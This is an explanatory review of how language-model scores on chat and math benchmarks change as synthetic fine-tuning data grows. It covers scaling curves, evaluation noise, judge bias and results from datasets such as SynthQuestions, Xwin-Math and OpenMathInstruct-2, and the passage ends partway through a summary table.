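# Does more synthetic instruction data keep improving language models, and where do the gains flatten on hard reasoning?

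## What is synthetic instruction data, and how is the effect of adding more of it measured?

Synthetic instruction data consists of training examples that pair an instruction with a response, where a language model generated the response and often the instruction too. Developers use it for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which follows pre-training. In pre-training, a model learns to continue text from the web, books and code. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. SFT corrects that by training the model to reproduce existing answers.

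People used to write those answers. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert judges that "synthetic has largely won" for this kind of data, and the datasets he lists show how fast it grew. Stanford Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 instructions and about 10 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tülu 3 (2024) had about a million instructions and 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million instructions and about 10 billion tokens. Anyone with a good model and the money to run it can make a million more instructions. Whether they would still raise scores has to be measured, and the answer depends a good deal on the test used and the definition of "flat".

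### Training a student on a teacher's answers

The model that writes the responses is the teacher, and the model that learns to imitate them is the student. The teacher can be much more capable than the student. *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (Chan, Pu and colleagues, 2024) used a teacher that solved 94.6% of a set of grade-school math problems and a student that started at 15.0%. People often call this practice distillation. Lambert points out that the word has an older, technical sense, in which the student matches the teacher's full probability distribution over possible next tokens. Synthetic instruction data contains only the text the teacher wrote.

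SFT works token by token. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Written out term by term, it is

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log P(r_1 \mid q) + \log P(r_2 \mid q, r_1) + \dots + \log P(r_T \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{T-1})\big]$$

Here q is the instruction, r₁ to r_T are the tokens of the response, and P is the probability the student gives to the next response token, given the instruction and all the earlier tokens. A token to which the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 99% adds 0.01. The loss does not depend on whether the response is correct, so a wrong solution serves as a target just as a right one does.

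In each training step, the software processes one batch of examples and adjusts the model's parameters once. An epoch is one pass over the whole dataset.

### From a web page to an example

An example starts from some seed material. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), the project behind OpenThoughts 3, sorts questions by how much of them a person wrote. Some come straight from forums and contests, some come from a model given existing documents as seeds, and some come from a model given almost no seed material.

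In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) took the middle route on a large scale. They filtered about 520,000 mathematical documents from a web collection and had one model write questions, partly by recombining concepts extracted from the documents. After removing duplicates and questions that overlapped with their tests, they had a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, write the answers. This gave them 7.4 million examples.

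In an invented example, the seed is a page of lecture notes on rates of work. A model reads it and writes a question: "Pump A fills a tank in 6 hours and pump B fills it in 3. If pump A runs alone for 2 hours and then both run, how long does the tank take to fill in total?" The teacher answers that pump A fills a third of the tank in its 2 hours alone. Both pumps together fill half a tank per hour, so the remaining two thirds take 4/3 hours, and the total is 3 hours 20 minutes. A developer can check this answer by sampling the teacher ten times and keeping the example only if most of the answers agree. Qin and colleagues skipped this check because they found the unchecked data good enough.

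Chan and colleagues distinguish three ways to make more examples from the same question. The teacher can write another solution to it. A model can reword the question, leaving the answer at 3 hours 20 minutes. Or it can write a new question with a different answer. For example, if a drain that empties a full tank in 12 hours opens when pump B starts, the total becomes 3 hours 36 minutes. Each method adds one example to the dataset, but the reworded question teaches less that is new, so dataset size is only a crude measure of how much new material the data contains.

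It is cruder still because examples differ so much in length. The pump answer above is a short solution, meaning a worked answer of a few hundred tokens at most. This was the usual form of synthetic math data before 2025. Qin and colleagues' median answer length ranged from 358 to 545 tokens, depending on how they made the question.

A reasoning trace is a different kind of response that can include false starts and checks. For the pumps, it might begin by averaging the two filling times, which gives 4.5 hours for both together. That can't be right, because pump B alone needs only 3 hours, so the trace might start again with rates, reach 3 hours 20 minutes, and confirm that pump A has delivered five ninths of the tank and pump B four ninths. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, treat such a response as a long rationale followed by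 a final answer, and the student trains on both parts. Traces run to thousands of tokens. By Lambert's figures, OpenThoughts 3 has 23 times as many instructions as Alpaca but about a thousand times as many tokens.

### The tests

GSM8K is the easiest of the tests relevant here. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them for testing. In a sample problem shown in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. Solutions take two to eight calculations.

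MATH is clearly harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A program can mark the answers by exact match. The full test set has 5,000 problems, and MATH500 is a subset of 500.

*OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test, with 8,476 mathematics and physics problems from olympiads and from the hardest parts of the Chinese college entrance exam. About two thirds of the problems are at entrance-exam level, so the set is a little easier than its name suggests, but the best model they tried in early 2024 scored 18%. Qin and colleagues, like many who work on synthetic math data, use only the mathematics problems.

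AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. It has 30 new problems each year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry rather than mathematics. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 198 four-option questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, even with web access. Random guessing would score about 25%, but Kopiczko and colleagues report 11.5% on GPQA for one of their student models, many of whose attempts hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

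Chat has no answer key, so AlpacaEval compares the tested model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair, giving the probability that it prefers the tested model's response. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a score of 50% means parity with the baseline.

The judge is biased toward long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. Their length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate the result if both responses were equally long, which narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Without this correction, a student model that only learned to write longer answers would appear to improve with more data.

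### How to read a scaling curve

A scaling curve plots test score against dataset size. The scores below are invented, for one student on three different tests.

| Examples | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 78 | 22 |
| 20,000 | 34 | 86 | 30 |
| 40,000 | 38 | 91 | 36 |
| 80,000 | 42 | 94 | 39 |
| 160,000 | 46 | 96 | 40 |
| 320,000 | 50 | 97 | 40 |
| 640,000 | 54 | 97 | 41 |

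On Test A, scores grow log-linearly, which means every doubling of the data adds the same amount, here 4 points. The points form a straight line when dataset size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width. On an ordinary axis, they form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, with half of the total gain in the first eighth of the axis, up to 80,000 examples. The curve flattens because of the axis, not the data, since each doubling still adds 4 points but the last one takes up half the axis.

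Still, Test A does flatten in the sense that each added example contributes less. The first doubling adds 4 points with 10,000 more examples and the last adds 4 points with 320,000 more, so the gain per example has fallen by a factor of 32. This happens on every log-linear curve from the start, because each equal gain takes twice as much new data as the one before. The amount of data required can be a serious problem. If Test A kept gaining 4 points per doubling, it would take nearly two billion examples to reach 100.

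Test B has hit a test ceiling. The student already answers nearly every question correctly, so its score could stay flat even if it were still improving at mathematics. The strongest models are now close to the ceiling on GPQA Diamond. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%, and the evaluation company Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Weaker models can still have room to improve on the same questions. The 7-billion-parameter student of Guha and colleagues scored 53.7%, so if its curve went flat there, a test ceiling could not be the reason.

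Scores on Test C plateau far below the maximum, and further doublings of the data add almost nothing. This kind of flattening would support the claim that more data has stopped helping on hard problems. Falling gain per example and test ceilings also occur, but neither is evidence for that claim.

Qin and colleagues, who fit a formula to their results, plot error rate rather than score against the number of tokens rather than examples, with both axes logarithmic. On such a plot, Test B's rise from 94 to 97 appears as a large drop because the error rate halves.

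### Thirty problems are not many

Telling a plateau from slow growth requires measuring small gains, and on AIME that is hard. One problem is worth 3.3 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. The aim is to learn the model's score on the pool. If the model tries each of n questions once and scores s, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the one on the pool) is √(s(1−s)/n). For 30 questions and a score of 50% this comes to 9.1 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 68%. The same arithmetic for the other tests:

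| Test | Questions | Worth of one question, in points | Standard error at 50%, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 | 9.1 |

Models pick their tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Evaluators therefore usually run the test many times and average the scores. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) shows one model scoring anywhere from 30% to 70% on AIME 2025 over repeated runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs, and recommend averaging at least ten runs. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a run-to-run deviation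 of 0.7 points on AIME 2024 with 64 attempts per problem.

That sounds like the end of the problem, but it isn't. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here x is the model's chance of solving a question, which varies by question, and σ² is the variance due to chance in a single attempt. Repeated attempts shrink only σ². If the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of x is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6, so even endless repetition only reduces the 9.1 points to 5.3. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, repetition does nothing, and the full 9.1 points come from which problems were on the exam. So the 0.7 in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* is the uncertainty in the model's score on those 30 problems and doesn't show how it would do on 30 others.

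Every point on a scaling curve comes from the same problems, so an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together, and some of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. More of it cancels when the two students' chances of solving each problem are more closely correlated. In the evenly spread case with endless repetition, the standard error of the difference is 5.3 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.4 points at 0.9. For two students that differ only in having seen 100,000 or 200,000 examples from the same source, the correlation is probably closer to 0.9. Even then, a true gain of 2 points per doubling would be easy to miss between neighbouring points, so a flat stretch of an AIME curve is weak evidence of a plateau unless it lasts for several doublings or also appears on other tests.

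AIME scores can also have errors that averaging doesn't fix. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) notes that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory, because the problems were in their pre-training data, but fail on tests that appeared later. Guha and colleagues kept AIME 2025 out of their design experiments and ran it only at the end, so their scores on it are more trustworthy than their other AIME scores.

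### More examples also mean more training

The other difficulty is that adding examples also lengthens training if the number of epochs and the batch size stay fixed. The number of training steps equals the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. Qin and colleagues used 3 epochs and batches of 512 at every dataset size, so their smallest run, on 100,000 examples, took about 590 steps, and their largest, on 7.4 million, took about 43,000, or 74 times as many. If the student trained on the largest dataset does better, the curve alone doesn't show whether the new examples helped or whether the student trained on the smallest dataset had not finished learning from the examples it had.

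Guha and colleagues varied their training settings with dataset size, because settings that suited the large datasets would have given the small ones too few steps. They used 13 epochs and batches of 32 below 1,000 examples, and 5 epochs, batches of 512 and a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment) above 31,600. This treats the small datasets more fairly and is probably the right choice for anyone who wants the best student at each size. But epochs, batch size and learning rate now change along the curve together with dataset size, and the number of examples processed, counting repeats, still rises about 1,500-fold between 300 examples and 1.2 million.

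Kopiczko and colleagues instead fix the total number of training steps, which they call the update budget, so that they can compare 400 examples seen 128 times with 51,200 examples seen once. This keeps training length equal, but the student with more examples sees each of them fewer times. Total training is the number of examples times the number of passes, so adding examples must change at least one of the other two. A curve with fixed epochs is useful to a developer who plans to make more data and train on all of it, while a curve with fixed steps is useful to one who has a set amount of computing and must decide how many different examples to use. The two curves can flatten in different places, or even slope in opposite directions.

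## Do chat scores keep rising as the data grows?

Chat scores do keep rising, but slowly. In the clearest experiment so far, going from 100,000 synthetic examples to a million raised a student model's AlpacaEval win rate from about 16% to 19%, or roughly one point per doubling. Switching datasets can change the score by far more than that, in either direction. Two influential papers from 2023 found no growth, and for a while many people considered the question settled.

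### In 2023, a thousand examples looked like enough

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open base model, on 1,000 examples. The researchers took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves and picked 50 from an existing collection of tasks. People wrote most of the answers, so the data is not synthetic, but the result shaped expectations for synthetic data.

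Crowd workers compared the student's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated the student's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer the student's responses to those of the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 synthetic examples. Adding 30 sample conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost everything it knows in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to answer in. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, and if it is right, a small dataset should be enough for fine-tuning.

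"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" also tested size directly, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Enlarging a training set from Stack Exchange up to 16-fold did not raise the helpfulness grades that ChatGPT gave the model's answers. Filtering the training answers for quality, with the size fixed at 2,000 examples, raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. The results show a plateau, but only for data from one website, and average grades on this scale can miss small gains.

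In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used synthetic responses, gathering nearly 90,000 conversations and answers that people had obtained from ChatGPT. They trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this data. Raters judged about 70% of the best model's responses to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the ratings levelled off quickly as the data grew, and scores on tests of knowledge and coding did not improve over the base model. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31%, while the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17% to 10% after training on the ChatGPT data.

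Changes in style may explain why the ratings levelled off so early. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time. That rose to 50% after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data and to 81% after 150 million, close to the 83% rate for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. GPT-4 classed 57% of the base model's responses as authoritative in tone, and 99% after the first 20 million tokens. A rater who judged mostly by confidence and layout would see little improvement after that.

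### SynthQuestions: from 100,000 examples to a million

The newer evidence comes from SynthQuestions, a dataset of a million examples that Zhu, Xu and colleagues built from web documents (*From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, 2025). They worried that models keep producing similar instructions when asked to invent them from nothing. People ask things because they have read something and want something, so their method gives the model a document, a user and a motive before it writes the instruction.

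To show the model what this looks like, Zhu and colleagues cut 1.92 million real conversations to 690,000 by removing noise and near-duplicates. LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger chat model, then scored each instruction on seven criteria, such as whether it asks for something specific and whether it takes several steps of reasoning. About 29,000 instructions met all seven. For each one, the team searched the web for a related page and had the 70B model invent a plausible user and a reason for asking.

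Zhu and colleagues then reversed the process by having a smaller model read a new web page, invent a user and a motive to match it, and write the instruction that this user would type. Given an abstract about detecting several mutations at once in thyroid samples, the model invented a medical researcher who is working on a diagnostic tool and asks how to avoid the high false negative rate of current tests. They dropped instructions that met fewer than three of the seven criteria, sorted the rest by topic and kept the highest-scoring ones in each topic, up to a million.

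Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B separately on random subsets of the data, starting at 100,000 examples and doubling in size. They report that the AlpacaEval score rose consistently with size. It was 15.6% at 100,000 examples, and at a million it was 18.9% with the correction for length and 19.2% without. They do not specify which of the two win rates the 15.6% is, but either way the gain is between three and four points over 3.3 doublings, or about one point per doubling. The standard error of a single score is a little over one point, so the total gain is probably real, but the gain from one doubling would be too small to distinguish from noise.

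Their other student, Qwen2.5-7B, gives a less encouraging picture:

| Examples | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17.25 | 16.03 | 1.10 |
| 200,000 | 17.89 | 14.64 | 1.06 |
| 400,000 | 18.19 | 16.04 | 1.11 |

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a positive relation between score and size, but the evidence for it is weak. The length-controlled rate rises by less than a point over two doublings of the data, and the raw rate ends where it began, which is consistent with either slow growth or no growth. Qwen2.5-14B trained on 100,000 examples reached 24.3% with the length correction, so doubling the size of the base model raised the score by seven points, compared with less than one from quadrupling the data.

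Some of LLaMA-3-8B's three-point gain may also come from longer training rather than from new instructions. Zhu and colleagues list three epochs and batches of 128, which means about 2,300 training steps for 100,000 examples and 23,400 for a million. They did not test this by training a student on the small subset for longer.

Still, the sweep does not directly contradict the 2023 plateaus. SynthQuestions averages about 800 tokens per example, so the smallest subset has about 80 million tokens and the full set 800 million. Gudibande and colleagues stopped at 150 million, just short of the second-smallest subset. Their raters also compared students with the ChatGPT of early 2023, which the best student already matched in most comparisons. AlpacaEval now uses GPT-4 Turbo for comparison, so a student at 19% has plenty of room to improve. The strong version of the old view, that a few thousand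 examples are enough, no longer holds. If LLaMA-3-8B kept gaining a point per doubling, it would need about 16 million examples to reach the 22.9% of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version, which had over 10 million examples plus preference training.

### Across datasets, size explains little

Infinity Instruct Subject is about 50% larger, with 1.46 million examples. In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model tag about 7 million existing instructions with the skills and knowledge each one requires. They selected about 1.2 million seeds that had rare tags, required many skills or were especially hard for a base model. A strong model rewrote the seeds into harder instructions and extended them into conversations of up to four rounds. They then trained a student model, looked for errors in its answers,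 and generated more examples to target those weaknesses. They removed anything too similar to the AlpacaEval prompts.

They compared the result with other public instruction datasets, using LLaMA-3-8B as the student for all of them. Arena-Hard is another model-judged chat test, with more demanding prompts and an older GPT-4 as the baseline. Seven of the datasets, in order of size:

| Dataset | Examples | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
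|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| UltraChat | 208,000 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| Magpie | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1,000,000 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| Infinity Instruct Subject | 1,460,000 | 36.2 | 35.3 |
| GenQA | 6,470,000 | 9.1 | 3.0 |

GenQA has over 20 times as many examples as Magpie but scores less than half as high. The datasets also differ in their instructions, teachers and answer lengths, so the table is not a scaling curve. But it does show that the gain of one point per doubling in SynthQuestions is small compared with the differences between datasets. A developer with 300,000 mediocre examples would gain much more by replacing them with better ones than by making 6 million more of the same.

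The 36.2% for Infinity Instruct Subject is impressive for a model of this size, but its cause is unclear. Du and colleagues describe the model that rewrote the seeds only as state-of-the-art, and a strong teacher model could account for much of the lead. They also did not measure how the score changes as their dataset grows, so they cannot tell whether 150,000 of their examples would have done nearly as well.

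They instead drew samples of 20,000 examples from their data and varied the content. Scores on both chat tests rose with coverage and depth. Coverage is how widely the instructions spread over subjects and tasks, and depth combines the number of skills an instruction needs with how poorly the base model predicts its answer. Coverage seemed to matter more at this size. This is one possible explanation for why scores grow slowly in a sweep like that of SynthQuestions. A larger random subset covers more of the subjects and tasks in the pool, but each doubling adds fewer new ones than the last.

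Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) quantified a similar idea in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*. Over 36 training sets of 20,000 examples, coverage and depth accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the student's loss on held-out examples. However, loss can be a poor guide to chat quality. When Zhou and colleagues followed their model through training, its held-out loss got worse while ChatGPT's grades for its responses got better.

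### What the judge rewards

The judge's bias toward long responses can change which dataset comes out ahead, as the 100,000-example comparisons in Zhu and colleagues show. SynthQuestions examples are about 800 tokens long, compared with about 350 for OpenHermes 2.5. With Qwen2.5-14B as the student, SynthQuestions had the higher raw win rate, at 22.2% against 13.2%. After the length correction, OpenHermes 2.5 was slightly ahead, at 24.9% against 24.3%.

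The correction adjusts for length but not for confident wording, tidy lists or an opening summary. Gudibande and colleagues found that student models pick up such habits from imitation data. The student's use of lists kept getting closer to ChatGPT's up to 150 million tokens, so part of a rising scaling curve can reflect better mimicry. If these habits stayed constant along the curve, they would shift every point equally and wouldn't affect the comparison.

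Chat scores may also be inflated when the judge resembles the teacher. A student trained on text from GPT-4 learns to write like AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and may score higher for the resemblance. In Gudibande and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4 favoured ChatGPT's responses over the students' slightly more than human raters did. GPT-4 may have preferred a related model's responses, or it may have caught more of the students' mistakes. This bias is less of a concern for SynthQuestions, whose teacher was a LLaMA model, than for Infinity Instruct Subject, whose seed pool included instruction data generated with GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

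A rising chat score is still decent evidence that people would like the responses more. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers on 78% of comparisons, while crowd workers agreed with each other on 82%, using a measure that gives half credit for some ties. But a higher score is weak evidence that the responses are more often right, because human raters without expert knowledge are also swayed by a confident tone.

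A student model can match its teacher on one chat test and still be well behind it on a harder one. Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student on a million examples, then gave it a further round of training on pairs of better and worse responses. The extra round raised its raw AlpacaEval score from 19.2% to 33.8%, just above the 33.2% of its 70-billion-parameter teacher. On the more demanding prompts of Arena-Hard, however, the student scored 24.8%, little more than half the teacher's 44.5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the harder tasks may call for a larger model.

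IFEval uses a program instead of a judge to test whether each response obeys explicit constraints such as a word limit, so it would be a useful check on the chat curves. Zhu and colleagues report it for LLaMA-3-8B at a million examples (57.1%) and for Qwen2.5-7B at 100,000 (48.7%). Because both the student model and the data size differ, these two scores can't show whether IFEval results improve with more data.

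### The same data and reasoning scores

Zhou and colleagues measured only chat, as did Du and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues also tested arithmetic, and the million examples improved it more than conversation. LLaMA-3-8B scored 58.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, after training on 100,000 examples and 70.5% after training on a million, a gain of 3.7 points per doubling. The test has 1,319 questions, so a 12-point gain is far too large to be noise.

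The gain depends on what the examples contain. Zhu and colleagues had mixed mathematical and programming documents into their web pages. When they built a 100,000-example set without these documents, AlpacaEval hardly moved, from 15.6% to 15.5%, while GSM8K dropped by eight points. So a chat score can stay almost the same when mathematical ability changes a lot. The same is true at a larger scale with MAmmoTH2, a dataset of 10 million examples supplemented with math and code data. LLaMA-3-8B scored within half a point on length-controlled AlpacaEval whether it was trained on MAmmoTH2 or SynthQuestions, but on the competition problems of MATH it scored 35.8% with MAmmoTH2 and 22.7% with SynthQuestions.

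This also helps explain the flat ability scores of 2023. Gudibande and colleagues found that 6,000 synthetic questions in the style of Natural Questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on that test from 17% to 22%, although the much larger set of general ChatGPT conversations had lowered it. The student models improved at what their examples covered. GSM8K scores at two sizes are not enough to show how the gains from mathematical data change as the data grows.

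## How do scores on standard math tests change from thousands to millions of examples?

Scores on GSM8K and MATH rose with almost every increase in data that researchers tried in 2024, from about a thousand examples to 14 million. On MATH, the harder of the two tests, doubling the data usually added between two and six points, compared with about one point on AlpacaEval. Reasoning models had largely saturated both tests by 2025, so these scores are outdated as a measure of what language models can do. But the experiments still provide some of the longest scaling curves for short solutions.

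### Xwin-Math: from 7,500 examples to 960,000

GSM8K and MATH each have about 7,500 training questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, trained LLaMA-2 7B on larger and larger portions of each set. The model's scores were still rising when it was trained on the full sets, reaching 50.2% on GSM8K and 8.4% on MATH. To get more training data, they had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions, each modelled on one from the training set.

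In one GSM8K question, Randy has 60 mango trees and 5 fewer than half as many coconut trees. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a version in which Maria has 80 apple trees and 4 fewer than a third as many cherry trees. As the prompt instructed, it then solved its own question as a check, and it changed the 80 to 81 because a third of 80 is not a whole number. In a separate step, it wrote the solution for the student model to learn from.

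These questions worked almost as well as the real ones. After training on 7,500 of them, the student scored 49.5% on GSM8K and 7.9% on MATH. Li and colleagues then made 960,000 examples in the style of GSM8K and 480,000 in the style of MATH, and trained a separate student on each set. These students, named Xwin-Math, reached 82.6% on GSM8K and 40.6% on MATH, with no plateau on either test.

As the number of examples grew, the gain from each doubling shrank on GSM8K but rose on MATH. On GSM8K, the student gained 7.9 points per doubling between 940 and 7,500 examples, and 4.7 points per doubling after that. On MATH, it gained only 1.3 points per doubling over the same initial range, then 5.5. Results up to 7,500 examples would therefore have understated how much more data helps with competition problems.

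### The student can often solve the problem, but not reliably

Li and colleagues also had the student model trained on 7,500 examples answer each question 256 times. On GSM8K, it answered 97.7% of the questions correctly at least once, but only 48.2% of all its answers were right. On MATH, the two figures were 72.0% and 7.9%. They call this the "instability issue", meaning that the model can produce a correct solution but often doesn't.

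In one example problem, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The student model correctly worked out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds but added the three numbers incorrectly, getting 605. When it answered again with some randomness in its choice of tokens, it got the correct total of 595. The student model trained on 960,000 examples got 595 on its first attempt.

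Li and colleagues' results suggest that more data mainly makes the student model err less often. They estimated how often a single step of a GSM8K solution is right, assuming that every step has the same chance of success. Their estimate rose from 78.9% at 7,500 examples to 94.2% at 960,000, which raises the chance of getting every step of a four-step problem right from 39% to 79%. They also tracked a 70-billion-parameter student as its training data grew. The share of questions it could solve at least once in 256 attempts hardly changed, while the share of its answers that were correct rose a lot.

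This is decent evidence, but it probably overstates what the small student could already do. The GSM8K score, at 97.7%, had almost no room to rise, so MATH is the only real test of the idea. The marking also covers only the final answer, and a model with 256 attempts will sometimes be right by luck. *OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which another small model had to find the probability of rolling a total of 15 with two eight-sided dice. The model counted two impossible rolls, 3 + 12 and 4 + 11, and still reached the correct answer of 1/32.

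In *Skywork-Math*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2024) take similar score gains as evidence that fine-tuning can give a small model strong mathematical reasoning, contrary to Zhou and colleagues' view that nearly everything comes from pre-training. But Zeng's team scored only one answer per question, so their results can't show whether the model gained new ability or became more reliable.

### MathScale and Skywork-Math: past two million

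In *MathScale*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted questions less tied to existing ones. They had GPT-3.5 extract about 2,000 topics and 9,000 smaller "knowledge points" from some 20,000 seed questions, then linked those that occurred together. Random walks along the links produced new combinations, and GPT-3.5 wrote a question and answer for each, for a total of 2 million pairs. The seed questions came from the training sets of a ten-test benchmark that includes GSM8K and MATH.

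Tang and colleagues describe the growth on all ten tests as nearly logarithmic. LLaMA-2 7B averaged 11.5% with 5,000 examples, 14.5% with 25,000 and 37.5% with the full dataset. The average rose 1.3 points per doubling of the data up to 25,000 examples and 3.6 points per doubling after that, so the curve got steeper, as the MATH curve did for Xwin-Math. Part of the later gain may come from the benchmark's own training questions, which the full dataset also included.

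Skywork-Math reached 2.5 million examples, with GPT-4 as the teacher. Zeng and colleagues trained three students of 7 billion parameters, one of which, DeepSeekMath, had already seen 120 billion tokens of mathematical text in pre-training. Their experiments give these scores on MATH:

| Examples | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 15.2 | 27.8 | 39.9 |
| 360,000 | 29.4 | 39.7 | 43.7 |
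| 1,000,000 | 37.8 | 44.6 | – |
| 1,500,000 | 40.5 | 45.9 | – |
| 2,100,000 | 45.6 | 49.1 | 48.6 |
| 2,500,000 | 47.7 | 51.2 | 49.9 |

DeepSeekMath was 25 points ahead of LLaMA-2 at 60,000 examples but only two points ahead at 2.5 million, by which point Mistral had overtaken DeepSeekMath. Enough synthetic examples made up for most of the missing mathematical pre-training, at least on this test.

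Zeng and colleagues write that the curve was beginning to plateau before they added the last 400,000 examples, which they generated from the harder MATH questions. The scores above only partly support this. Mistral's gain per doubling shrank from 4.6 points to 2.2 between 1 million and 1.5 million examples, but LLaMA-2 slowed much less. Both models rose by at least three points as the data grew to 2.1 million examples.

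The final increase, from 2.1 to 2.5 million examples, is also only a quarter of a doubling. At each student's average gain per doubling up to that point, it would have added 1.5 points for LLaMA-2, 1.0 for Mistral and 0.4 for DeepSeekMath. The actual gains were 2.1, 2.1 and 1.2 points, so the harder problems may have contributed up to about one point beyond the effect of size. Even that is uncertain because the students trained on the harder problems in a separate final stage, so size, difficulty and order all changed together.

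A cleaner comparison kept the dataset at 360,000 examples but used hard problems instead of a random selection. LLaMA-2 gained seven points on MATH, but the other two student models each gained less than one.

### OpenMathInstruct-2: 14 million examples

*OpenMathInstruct-1* (Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues, 2024) contains 1.8 million solutions to the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. *OpenMathInstruct-2* adds about 592,000 new questions. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct wrote 32 solutions to each new question, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the most common answer. Together with solutions to the original questions, these made up 14 million examples.

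Toshniwal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1, 2, 5 and 14 million examples. Its MATH score rose at every step, reaching 67.8%, and they saw "no signs of saturation". The model trained on 1 million examples beat NuminaMath-7B-CoT, another open model, which scored 55.2%. The other 13 million examples therefore added less than 12.6 points, or at most about 3.3 points per doubling on average.

Most of those 13 million were probably new solutions to old questions. The smaller subsets represented all questions as equally as possible, so the 1-million subset would have had one or two solutions for nearly every question, while the full dataset has an average of 23. In Xwin-Math, by contrast, every added example brought a new question. The repeated questions could explain some of the slower growth. Toshniwal and colleagues found that, with the size fixed at 256,000 examples, going from 1,000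 different questions to 6,500 raised the score on held-out MATH problems by about 10 points.

### The curves side by side

| Dataset | Student | Teacher | Test | Examples | First and last score | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math | LLaMA-2 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 7,500 to 960,000 | 49.5 → 82.6 | 4.7 |
| Xwin-Math | LLaMA-2 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | MATH | 7,500 to 480,000 | 7.9 → 40.6 | 5.5 |
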